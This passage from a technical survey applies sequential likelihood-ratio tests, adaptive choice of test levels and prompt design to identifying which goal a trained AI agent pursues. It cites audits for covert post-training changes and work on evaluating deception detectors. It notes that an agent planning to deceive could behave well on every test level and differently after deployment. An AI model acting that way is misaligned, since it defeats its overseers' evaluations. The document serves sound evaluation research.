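Suppose the evaluator has two levels, each with three directions the agent can take. On the doorway level, the coin lies in the exit doorway, so "collect the coin" and "reach the exit" predict the same behavior. On the blind-spot level, the coin lies in the guard's blind spot, so "collect the coin" and "avoid the guard" predict the same behavior. As before, the agent takes its preferred direction with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. The divergences, in nats per trial, are:

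| Pair of goals | Doorway level | Blind-spot level |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and exit | 0 | 0.439 |
| Coin and guard | 0.439 | 0 |
| Exit and guard | 0.439 | 0.439 |

If the agent wants the coin, a test that uses only one level can never finish, because each level separates the coin goal from only one rival. If the evaluator uses the doorway level in a fraction q of trials, the evidence for the coin goal grows by an average of 0.439q nats per trial against the guard goal and 0.439(1 − q) against the exit goal. The test's length depends mainly on the smaller rate, which is largest at q = 1/2, where both are 0.220. If the agent wants the exit, the blind-spot level separates that goal from both rivals, so using only that level is best.

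In general, let D_u(i||j) be the divergence in situation u, and let q(u) be the share of trials spent in u. The single divergence from the nearest rival becomes

D*_i = max over q of min over j ≠ i of Σ_u q(u) D_u(i||j),

and the first-order expected sample size becomes a/D*_i. With a = ln 200, the three-goal threshold for alpha = 0.01, the example gives:

| True goal | Best mixture | D*_i (nats) | Expected sample size | With an even mixture throughout |
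|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Half of each level | 0.220 | 24 | 24 |
| Reach the exit | Blind-spot level only | 0.439 | 12 | 24 |
| Avoid the guard | Doorway level only | 0.439 | 12 | 24 |

The error bound needs no change. The probability of choosing a situation depends on the record and not on the true goal, so it cancels from every likelihood ratio.

No other way of choosing situations can do better to first order. By the earlier lower bound, the test must gather, on average, at least kl(1 − alpha, alpha) nats of evidence against each rival. The expected evidence against rival j is now the sum, over situations u, of the expected number of trials in u times D_u(i||j). Dividing the expected numbers of trials by E_i[T] gives a mixture of situations, and under any mixture the expected evidence against at least one rival is at most D*_i per trial. So E_i[T] is at least kl(1 − alpha,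 alpha)/D*_i. For an agent that wants the coin, this bound is 4.503/0.220, or about 20.5 trials.

The bound would be the same for an evaluator who knew the true goal from the start and only had to prove it. *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations and Non-Uniform Control Cost* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) calls the optimal rule "self-tuning" because it reaches the best rate whichever goal is true, even though the true goal isn't specified in advance. The proof also covers observations that depend on the previous one, which somewhat relaxes the usual assumption of independence.

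At ordinary error rates, the random draw in step 2 wastes trials. The coin's lead over the exit changes only on the blind-spot level, and its lead over the guard only on the doorway level. If the agent wants the coin and the evaluator always uses the level where the coin's lead is smaller, both leads reach five after about 25 trials, 12.5 on each level. Drawing the level at random takes roughly a third longer, because one lead often reaches five while the other is still short of it. If the agent wants the exit, choosing by the smaller lead takes about 15 trials, with 12.5 on the blind-spot level and 2.5 on the doorway level before the exit goal takes the lead.

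Choosing each situation based on earlier results can help even when the number of trials is fixed. Nitinawarat and colleagues consider an event at one of three places and a sensor that can check one place at a time. If 10% of readings are wrong, a schedule fixed in advance reduces the error probability by a factor of at most e^0.341 per reading in the long run. Always checking the most likely place reduces it by a factor of at least e^0.445 per reading, which saves about a quarter of the readings when the target error probability is very small. With only two hypotheses and a fixed number of readings, adapting gives no such gain, because the same situation is best throughout.

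### Situations that are blind to some pairs

Chernoff's proof assumes that every situation separates every pair of hypotheses, so that D_u(i||j) is positive for all u, i and j. Under this assumption, the true hypothesis soon takes the lead however the evaluator chooses situations. Few realistic sets of levels satisfy the assumption, and both levels in the example violate it.

Nitinawarat and colleagues remove the assumption by having the evaluator occasionally choose a situation uniformly at random, regardless of which goal is ahead. The test then keeps gathering evidence on every pair of goals that some situation can separate. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli schedule this exploration at trials 1, a, a², a³ and so on, rounded up, where a (here not the threshold) is a number slightly above 1. The gaps between these trials grow, so the share of trials spent exploring shrinks toward zero as the test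 gets longer, though exploration can take up most of a short test. With a = 1.1, the evaluator explores in 19 of the first 24 trials, but in only 24 of the 900 trials from 101 to 1,000.

For a list in which each goal has its own verdict, Chernoff's rule may not need this repair. Whenever a false goal leads, step 2 picks a mixture that separates it from every rival, including the true goal. The evidence for the true goal over the false leader therefore grows on average in those trials, and it never shrinks on average in the others. In the two-level example, the expected number of trials in which "reach the exit" falsely leads is at most about nine, however small alpha is. Vershinin and colleagues note that Chernoff's scheme stays asymptotically optimal if each pair is separated by at least one situation. The danger is greater in Chernoff's original problem with two groups of hypotheses, where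 the rule separates the leader only from the other group. It can settle on the wrong member of the right group and keep using a mixture that is slow for the true one.

Nitinawarat and Veeravalli acknowledge that switching back to exploration repeatedly may be impractical. They point to a 1963 procedure by Kiefer and Sacks that explores first and switches only once. An evaluator who has to rebuild the environment for each kind of level might prefer that procedure.

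When situations require different amounts of resources, the evaluator should maximize the divergence from the nearest rival per unit of resources, and the stopping rule stays the same. Suppose a third level puts the coin, the exit and the blind spot in three different directions, so that each trial yields 0.439 nats against every rival. For an agent that wants the coin, this level is worth using as long as a trial on it takes fewer resources than one trial on each of the simpler levels combined. For an agent that wants the exit, it is no more useful than the blind-spot level alone.

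### Finding a leader among many goals

Chernoff's rule says little about how to find a plausible leader in a long list, and this can take far longer than confirming one. Naghshvar and Javidi separate the two parts of the cost. They minimize the expected number of observations plus L times the error probability, so L is the cost of a wrong verdict measured in observations. For M equally likely goals, the main terms of their lower bound are Burnashev's, with L in place of 1/alpha:

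ln M / I_max + ln L / D_max,

where I_max and D_max are now the largest values in any available situation. Smaller terms, including one that grows like ln ln(LM), reduce the bound somewhat.

Their upper bound comes from a procedure with two phases. In the first, no goal has a posterior probability above some cutoff r, which must be more than one half, and the evaluator uses a mixture of situations that is informative about all the goals. Once a goal passes r, the evaluator switches to a mixture chosen to confirm that goal, and returns to the first phase if its probability falls back. The test stops at a posterior probability of 1 − 1/L. For equal priors, the total cost is at most

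[ln M + ln(r/(1 − r)) + ξ + 1] / I_2 + (average over goals of ln L / D_i) + 1.

Here ξ is the largest log-likelihood ratio that one observation can produce. I_2 and D_i are the rates of progress that the two mixtures guarantee, whatever the evaluator currently believes about the rivals.

Naghshvar and Javidi apply these bounds to a noisy search for one target among M locations, which translates easily into a search for an agent's goal. Suppose an agent wants one of 1,000 objects. In each trial, the evaluator chooses how to divide the objects between two rooms, and the agent enters the room with the object it wants 90% of the time. For a permitted error of 1%, the Fano bound gives a minimum of 18 trials on average. With L = 100 and r just above one half, the two-phase procedure needs at most about 31.

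Chernoff's rule would put the currently leading object alone in one room and the other 999 in the second. This works very well for confirming the right object but poorly for finding it. Most trials rule out only one candidate, so the search takes nearly 800 trials on average. The number of extra trials does not grow as the permitted error shrinks, so the rule is still first-order optimal for this list of 1,000 objects.

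How much of this saving carries over depends on which situations the evaluator can build. The search is fast because the evaluator can split the objects in any way. If each level could isolate only one goal, the first phase would have no advantage.

In the two-level example, the second phase also has a guaranteed rate of only 0.105 nats per trial for the coin goal, less than half the 0.220 nats of Chernoff's mixture, because the guarantee has to hold for any division of belief between the two rivals. Naghshvar and Javidi prove that the procedure's cost stays within a bounded amount of the optimum if, for every goal, the guaranteed rate equals the divergence from the hardest rival in the situation that best separates the two. For the coin goal, that divergence is 0.439 nats, so the condition fails.

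They also analyze a procedure that starts with a mixture of situations that separates every pair of goals, then switches to Chernoff's mixture once a goal passes the cutoff. It is first-order optimal for any fixed list in which every pair of goals can be separated by some situation, and it doesn't have to keep exploring indefinitely. But the proven bound for its first phase grows at least as fast as the cube of ln M, so the theory doesn't establish that the procedure handles long lists well.

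The analysis also shows that the best policy is to guess without observing anything if L is below ln M / I_max and the list is long enough. In the search among 1,000 objects, this threshold is about 19, so a test is justified only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth more than about 19 trials.

### Eliminating goals in rounds

Vershinin and colleagues argue that an evaluator should discard goals that are almost certainly wrong instead of looking directly for the correct one. They propose three algorithms, called Φ, Φ-Δ and I, which all compare two predictions by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

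Φ works in rounds. At the start of each round, it groups the remaining goals that predict identical behavior, separately for each situation. It picks the situation whose closest two groups are farthest apart, then runs the pairwise test on that situation's groups until one wins. Only the winning group goes on to the next round. In the example, the two levels are equally good, so suppose Φ starts with the blind-spot level. The first round compares "exit" with the group of "coin" and "guard". If the pair wins, a second round on the doorway level decides between "coin" and "guard".

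Φ-Δ also groups goals whose predictions are merely close, which shortens each round but may add rounds. The third algorithm, I, picks the situation with the largest distance between any two remaining goals and drops a goal as soon as it loses to any other. It can then switch situations without waiting for a winner.

All three keep the total error below alpha with the usual threshold ln[(M − 1)/alpha]. For Φ-Δ, this guarantee requires that the predictions in each situation belong to a one-parameter family, such as success rates. With such a family, the evaluator may also be able to split the remaining goals into two well-separated halves in every round, which reduces the factor M − 1 to roughly the number of rounds. For 32 goals and alpha = 0.01, splitting takes five rounds and lowers the threshold from 8.0 to about 6.2 nats.

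Vershinin and colleagues call their algorithms asymptotically optimal in a weaker sense than the earlier theorems do. They prove that the expected number of observations grows in proportion to ln(1/alpha), but not that the constant is the best possible, and in the example it isn't. If the agent wants to avoid the guard, Φ takes about 12.5 trials on the blind-spot level to eliminate the exit, then another 12.5 on the doorway level to eliminate the coin. The doorway level alone would have eliminated both at the same time. Φ therefore takes about 25 trials, while choosing by the smaller lead takes about 15, and Φ still needs about twice the optimal number as errors become rare. Starting with the doorway level would cause the same kind of delay for agents that want the exit. A better order of situations can reduce the average, but Vershinin and colleagues prove that finding the best order is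 NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every long list.

Their simulations are more favorable to elimination. In the first, a receiver must identify which of 32 users is transmitting by probing one of 16 frequency bands at a time. Each user sends −8 or 8 on each band, shifted by a fixed random offset between −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The Φ-Δ and I methods had the lowest average costs, with I slightly ahead. They beat Chernoff's scheme and an earlier elimination algorithm that takes a fixed number of samples per round. They also beat the first of Naghshvar and Javidi's procedures described above that uses Chernoff's mixture. In a second simulation, with 10 bands that were either silent or very loud, the I method needed roughly a tenth as many samples as Chernoff's scheme for the same prescribed error. The earlier elimination algorithm's cost never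 fell below about 180, on a scale where guessing immediately has a cost of less than 1.

These results support the case for discarding many goals at once, since Φ-Δ removed about half of the remaining users in each round. They provide little evidence about goals with similar predictions. To make the first simulation harder, Vershinin and colleagues gave two users the same signal on every band except the last. On that band, however, the signals were at least 14 standard deviations apart, so a single sample from it is practically conclusive.

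Vershinin and colleagues also argue that searching for a winner is inefficient on long lists because separating two closely related hypotheses takes an enormous number of samples. Elimination can postpone that comparison but can't avoid it if one of the two is true. Any method needs at least kl(1 − alpha, alpha) divided by the largest available D_u(i||j) to separate goal i from rival j. For "collect the coin" and "collect anything shiny", that was 159 trials on the original level, and eliminating the exit and guard goals first doesn't change this number. If there is only one kind of situation and no two goals predict the same behavior, Φ is the pairwise test.

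A better level can reduce the minimum number of trials. Suppose the evaluator puts the coin and a shiny bottle in different directions, and these directions have probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 under the coin goal but 0.4 each under "anything shiny". The divergence rises from 0.0283 to 0.105 nats, and the minimum falls to 43 trials. Eliminating the other goals helps because the evaluator can then spend every remaining trial on this level. When the list contains a close pair, however, designing such a level will usually save more trials than changing the order in which the other goals are eliminated.

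### Building the cheapest set of prompts

The evaluator must decide which situations to build before choosing among them. Das and Gupta study this decision for the task of identifying which of M language models is behind an interface. The evaluator can build modules, such as a family of prompts or an interactive environment. Each module has a one-time cost and makes certain evaluations available. Every evaluation starts in a fresh context, so earlier conversations don't affect the response.

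Since responses can be long, Das and Gupta sort them into a small number of categories, such as success, failure or a type of error. For each pair of models and each evaluation, they add up the absolute differences between the two models' category probabilities. This sum is a distance from 0 to 2, equal to twice the total variation distance. A set of modules is η-separating if, for every pair of models, at least one of its evaluations gives a distance of η or more.

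Finding the cheapest such set is a weighted set cover problem. The items to cover are the M(M − 1)/2 pairs of models, each module covers the pairs it separates, and the evaluator wants to cover every pair at the lowest total cost. In the example with three goals, the doorway level covers coin–guard and exit–guard, and the blind-spot level covers coin–exit and exit–guard. If each costs 1 to build, using both is cheaper than building a single level that separates all three pairs at a cost of 3, but not if that level costs 1.5. Set cover is NP-hard, but a greedy method that repeatedly takes the module with the lowest cost per newly covered pair stays within a logarithmic factor of the lowest total cost.

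The separation η also limits how many queries the evaluator needs to identify the model. For a permitted error δ, at most

(M − 1) × ⌈(8/η²) ln[(M − 1)/δ]⌉

queries suffice, where the half-brackets mean rounding up.

The proof uses a tournament. For any two models, some evaluation has a set of response categories to which the two models assign probabilities at least η/2 apart. The evaluator runs this evaluation n times and picks the model whose predicted frequency is closer to the observed one. If one of the two models is true, it loses with probability at most e^(−nη²/8) by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average falls far from its expected value. The winner is then compared with the next model on the list, so M − 1 comparisons are enough, and the choice of n keeps the probability that the true model loses any of them below δ.

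Apart from its logarithmic factor, the upper bound grows linearly with M because each match may need its own prompt. For η = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, it is 1,503 queries for 10 models and 24,057 for 100. A procedure that stops early or reuses responses may need far fewer. In the two-level example, η is 0.8 and the bound for a 1% error is 134 trials, while choosing by the smaller lead takes between 15 and 25. Das and Gupta note that the smallest possible number of queries depends on the full response distributions and on how well the evaluator can combine evaluations, not just on η.

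For some sets of prompts, however, the linear growth is unavoidable. Suppose each model has its own secret phrase that triggers a distinctive reply, and all the models respond identically to everything else. The phrases separate every pair perfectly, but each query can check only one model, so the evaluator must try about half the phrases on average. A set of prompts chosen only to separate each pair in as few queries as possible may have this problem. An evaluator with a long list of models should also look for prompts that divide them into groups of similar size.

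The evaluator estimates the response probabilities from calibration samples, which can't show whether a distance lies just above or just below a single cutoff, so Das and Gupta use two cutoffs. With a chosen probability, every pair separated by at least the higher cutoff is counted as covered and no pair below the lower cutoff is. Pairs in between may or may not be counted.

Calibration can take far more samples than identification. With 10 models, 20 evaluations, four response categories, cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, and a 5% chance that calibration fails, the guarantee requires 5,306 samples for each combination of model and evaluation, or more than a million in all. Identifying the unknown model with a permitted error of 5% takes at most 2,340 more queries. The evaluator can reuse the calibration samples to test other unknown models from the same list, but adding a candidate to the list requires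 sampling it under every evaluation.

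## Running the test on a trained agent

With a real agent, most of the work comes before the first trial, because the test can only be as good as its list of goals and the action probabilities that go with them. A complete run has eight steps:

1. Write the list of candidate goals. It should contain the intended goal, any harmful goal that training could plausibly have produced, and simple habits such as "always go right".
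2. Obtain action probabilities for every goal in every test situation, either from a planner or from reference agents trained on that goal.
3. Decide what counts as one observation.
4. Calculate the divergence for every pair of goals, and merge any goals that the available situations can't separate.
5. Set the thresholds and the maximum number of trials.
6. Start each trial from a fresh context, so that the agent remembers nothing of earlier trials, and add the new log-likelihoods to the running sums.
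7. Stop when one goal leads every rival by the threshold. If the trials run out first, report the goals that survive.
8. Check that the accepted goal actually fits the record.

The evaluator has to finish the first three steps before seeing the data, because the error bound doesn't cover predictions adjusted to fit actions the agent has already taken.

If the agent may hold false beliefs, each hypothesis should pair a goal with a belief. Three goals and two possible beliefs make six hypotheses. For alpha = 0.01, going from three hypotheses to six raises the standard threshold only from 5.3 to 6.2 nats, though some of the new hypotheses may be hard to tell apart.

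### Where the action probabilities come from

A planner finds the best actions for each goal, and the evaluator then adds a model of the agent's mistakes. That model must give every possible action a nonzero probability, because if an action has probability zero under a goal, the test permanently rules out that goal when the agent takes the action even once by mistake.

Reference agents make the planner unnecessary. The method comes from goal recognition, a field of AI in which a program watches an actor and picks the actor's goal from a list. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained a separate table of action values for each goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. They scored the observed actions against each table, for instance by adding up the values of the actions taken. They stopped training early, so the tables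 were poor guides to reaching the goals, but the method still identified goals accurately.

A sequential test needs more than a ranking of the goals, however. A sum of action values is not a log-likelihood, so an evaluator cannot derive an error probability from its passing a threshold. *GRAIL* (2026) trains a policy for each goal to imitate recorded demonstrations. These need only show how an agent with that goal typically behaves, so the policy can also learn typical mistakes. If the policy gives probabilities for actions, an evaluator can use them directly in the test.

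A reference agent never behaves exactly like the agent under test, even if both had the same training goal. In *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They considered a company that hosts a language model, charges by the length of its answers and might secretly train it to write longer ones. An auditor has the advertised model and suspects the motive, but can't see the altered model. The auditor therefore trains its own copy to write long answers and runs a sequential likelihood ratio test of that copy against the advertised model.

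With the small model Llama-3.2-1B and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the auditor needed an average of 4.4 to 6.6 answers to detect the change, depending on a setting in the training reward. A test that used the altered model itself needed 1.8 to 2.5, so having only an independently trained copy made the test about two and a half to three times as long. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the change was so obvious that both tests needed about one answer. The auditor's false alarm rate was between 0% and 6% in samples of 100 runs, consistent with the permitted 5%.

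The false alarm rate stayed under control because the auditor knew the advertised model exactly. The proof of the error bound requires correct probabilities only for the true hypothesis. If a rival's probabilities are wrong but still add up to 1, the test will rarely choose it over the true hypothesis. But someone testing an agent's goals doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so all of them need accurate probabilities.

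Telling similar goals apart requires especially accurate estimates of action probabilities. Suppose the evaluator estimates these from 100 sampled trials of each reference agent. For "collect the coin" against "collect anything shiny", the true gain is 0.0283 nats per trial, and the estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.023. The estimate would have the wrong sign in a sizable minority of cases, and the test would then drift toward the wrong goal no matter how long it ran. With 10,000 sampled trials, the standard error falls to 0.0023.

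If a language model reasons before acting, its action probabilities can be estimated from how often it takes each action over repeated runs, as Arghal and colleagues did. The probability the model assigns to its final action word is not a substitute, because it approaches 1 once the model has finished reasoning, however uncertain the choice was beforehand.

They also found that mistakes depended strongly on difficulty. The model took an optimal action 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids but only 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids, so an evaluator should not assume the same error rate for both. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no statistically significant difference, so an evaluator can probably turn one well-understood level into several new ones without estimating the probabilities again.

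### Actions that depend on one another

An episode usually contains many actions, and each depends on the ones before. If the whole episode counts as one observation, its likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the actions, each computed given everything that happened earlier in the episode. The chain rule for divergences then gives the information per episode:

D(i||j) = sum over steps t of E_i[ D( p_i(next action | history) || p_j(next action | history) ) ].

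Suppose the agent first heads for the coin, the exit or the guard's blind spot, with the usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Halfway there, it may turn back. If it is heading for the place it wants, it continues with probability 0.9, and if it is heading for either of the other two, with probability 0.5. All other steps simply follow the chosen direction. For coin against exit, the contributions are:

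| Decision | Chance of facing it, if the agent wants the coin | Divergence (nats) | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 1 | 0.439 | 0.439 |
| Turn back on the way to the coin? | 0.6 | 0.368 | 0.221 |
| Turn back on the way to the exit? | 0.2 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| Turn back on the way to the blind spot? | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.762 nats per episode, so the two-goal test with alpha = 0.01 takes about six episodes to first order, compared with 10.5 using the first direction alone. The remaining steps add no information, because they are equally likely under both goals once the direction is known.

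If each episode starts from a fresh context and the levels are comparable, the episodes are independent and the earlier formulas for the expected sample size apply. If the agent keeps a memory that the evaluator can't erase, the evaluator must compute each probability given the whole record, including earlier episodes, and use a different theorem for the expected sample size.

*Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* proves that the pairwise test remains first-order optimal for dependent data under two conditions. First, for every pair of goals i and j, the average log-likelihood ratio per observation, λ_ij(n)/n, must settle at a positive, finite limit when i is true. Second, it must settle quickly enough that, for any margin of error, the expected number of times n at which the average differs from its limit by more than that margin is finite. Without the second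 condition, the test could have an infinite expected length even if the average settles. When both conditions hold, the limit replaces D(i||j) in the formula for the expected sample size.

Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli's 1999 theorem used a stricter condition, that the *last* time the average is off by more than the margin must have a finite expected value. Both theorems give only first-order optimality. Lorden's much sharper result for independent data is practically impossible to obtain for dependent data in general.

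An agent whose choices depend only on its last few trials will usually meet the condition, but an agent that remembers its first choice and repeats it forever will not. The first trial gives at most ln 3 nats of evidence in favor of any goal and later trials add none, so the test never ends. An evaluator who mistook the repetitions for independent choices would reach a lead of five after five trials and would be wrong 40% of the time.

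### What a cap does to the error statement

Without a cap, the three-goal test with a required lead of five accepts the right goal in at least 99% of runs. With a cap, some runs end without a verdict. Ending a run early can't cause a wrong acceptance, so the test still accepts a wrong goal in at most 1% of runs, but the evaluator can no longer guarantee that it accepts the right one in at least 99%.

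An evaluator who insists on a verdict and names the leading goal at the cap loses the 1% limit as well. For an agent that wants the coin, the approximate figures are:

| Maximum number of trials | No verdict | Wrong goal accepted | Wrong goal named if the leader always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20 | 19% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 30 | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

The limit applies to wrong acceptances as a share of all runs, including those that end without a verdict. With a cap of 10 trials, wrong acceptances make up 0.24% of all runs but 0.65% of verdicts. If the cap is far too low for the true goal, the test will rarely reach a verdict, and a large share of the verdicts it does reach may be wrong.

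Reporting the surviving goals keeps the 1% limit and uses more of the evidence than reporting "no verdict". On the invented record from the three-goal example, "avoid the guard" falls five counts behind the coin at trial 9. An evaluator who has to stop at trial 10 can report that the agent wants the coin or the exit, and can later raise the cap and continue from the same sums.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often evaluate an AI system on 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way which cases to try and when to stop. A tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value this way will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues instead use measures of evidence that, like the likelihood ratio, remain valid under any stopping rule, and they sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations.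 They test whether a system performs badly on some sizable group of inputs, rather than which goal it has. They warn that passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor's search would have found a weakness had there been one.

### The nearest published experiments

No one appears to have published a sequential test of three or more candidate goals on a trained agent. Harris and colleagues come closest, because their auditor tests for the effects of a suspected reward, but they compare only two hypotheses. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) tests many hypotheses at once, but they are about which final answer a language model gives most often to a question.

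Several other projects test an agent's performance. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an agent's pass rate has fallen from 90% to 80%. It reports that the test detects the fall after 34 trials on average, compared with 109 for a fixed-length test. The saving is probably overstated, because any test with the stated error rates, 5% and 10%, needs at least 45 trials on average.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a sequential test of whether an agent's current attempt at a task will succeed. After each step, a verifier model scores the attempt so far. The test takes the ratio of the score sequence's probability among failed attempts to its probability among successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio passes a threshold. These probabilities are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimated the ratio from a few hundred attempts with known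 outcomes.

With exact probabilities, the usual threshold of 1/alpha would be enough. With estimated ratios, a refined version of it exceeded the permitted false alarm rate on two of the three datasets shown. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from data. They took successful attempts that they had not used for the estimate, recorded the highest ratio that each one reached, and chose a threshold that few of them exceeded. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the results for a permitted false alarm rate of 40% were:

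| Method | False alarms | Failing attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, theoretical threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier scores, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold set from data | 31% | 78% |

Stopping attempts that looked likely to fail also saved computation. On a set of mathematics problems, the agent kept 86% of its original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

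An evaluator of goals could set thresholds in the same way. They would run each reference agent many times, up to the cap each time, and record the largest lead that any rival goal gained over the agent's own goal. They would then set the threshold so that few runs exceed it. An error of 1% with 95% confidence in the threshold requires at least 299 runs per goal, which is up to 8,970 trials for each reference agent if the cap is 30 trials. The threshold allows for errors in the estimated probabilities, but only if the agent under test behaves like one of the reference agents.

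One possible shortcut is to have a language model read the record and judge the goals itself. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models in four standard planning domains in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. Each model received a list of about 14 candidate goals and part or all of a planned sequence of actions. It had to give every goal a probability and return the most likely goal or goals. An answer counted as correct if it included the true goal. For comparison, a conventional method counted how many of each goal's necessary steps had already occurred.

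| Recognizer | Correct with 10% of actions shown | Correct with all actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional method | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B scored high with few actions partly because it hedged, returning an average of 4.9 goals compared with 1.3 for the conventional method. GPT-4o hardly improved with ten times as much evidence. Its explanations often contradicted its probabilities, and it tended to favor the first goal on the list. A sequential test depends on evidence that accumulates, so an evaluator shouldn't use probabilities like these in place of likelihoods. More recent models may do better, but the evaluator would still have to measure their error rates on agents with known goals. Brown and Young's maze agents might be suitable because their training histories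 are known, although an agent may not have learned to seek exactly the object it had to reach in training.

Besides studying the agent's behavior, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct, from the agent's internal activations, a map of where it represented itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map.

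Many of the agent's apparent errors in a goal test may therefore come from a wrong picture of the level rather than from random noise or a different goal. An evaluator could compute the action probabilities from the reconstructed map, which might bring them closer to the agent's behavior, but only about 70% of the map's grid cells are correct. Altering the activations at a single layer did not change the agent's actions, so the experiments don't show that the agent uses the information from which the map was reconstructed.

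### The objection that goals are underdetermined

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that anyone can confidently attribute goals to current language models. An observer can often infer an agent's desires, beliefs or actions from the other two. For example, observers can assume that animals want things such as food and safety, and infer their beliefs from their actions. But a language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, which makes attribution "very underdetermined". Its beliefs also change easily with the prompt, and it may respond to a described situation by playing a role.

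Smith and colleagues add that there may be no fact about which of several attributions is correct. Someone who says they left their keycard at home may not believe anything more precise about where it is. Similarly, two descriptions of an agent's goal may make the same predictions in every situation that matters, with nothing else to decide between them.

One reply is that the test doesn't depend on such a fact, because it compares only the listed predictions. "The agent wants the coin" is short for "this rule for choosing actions makes the record at least 200 times as probable as any other rule on the list". Smith and colleagues themselves hold a similar view, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behavior.

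The reply succeeds for the situations in the test but is weaker for predictions about new ones, which are the reason for asking about goals. A reflex learned in training and a plan to deceive can produce the same actions on every test level but different actions after deployment. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the prompt and the circumstances to tell such cases apart, and suggest that agents that take real actions may be easier to interpret than chatbots. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) makes a related case for recording and perturbing an agent's actions instead of scoring outcomes. In its example, two negotiators win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats, so a test that recorded only the discount could not tell them apart.

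Role-play also limits a verdict to the system prompt used in the trials. If the agent pursues the coin under one prompt and the exit under another, each verdict is correct only for its own prompt. If an evaluator mixes trials from both prompts, none of the candidates is correct unless the list includes "coin under one prompt, exit under the other".

### When the list or the probabilities are wrong

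Let p be the agent's actual action probabilities, which may match no entry on the list. The log-likelihood ratio of goal i over goal j then grows by an average of

D(p||p_j) − D(p||p_i)

per observation. A long test therefore tends to accept the entry whose predictions are closest to the agent's behavior, as measured by this divergence. Alpha no longer limits anything, since no entry on the list is right. The verdict means only that the accepted entry predicted the record much better than the others did, and the agent may do something quite different on a new level.

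Checking the fit can expose many such cases. In the earlier example of a guard avoider tested only for the coin and the exit, the agent avoids the guard about 37 times in the test's roughly 62 trials. Whichever goal the test accepts predicts about 12, with a standard deviation of 3. Counting the actions reveals this mismatch, which the likelihood ratio doesn't show.
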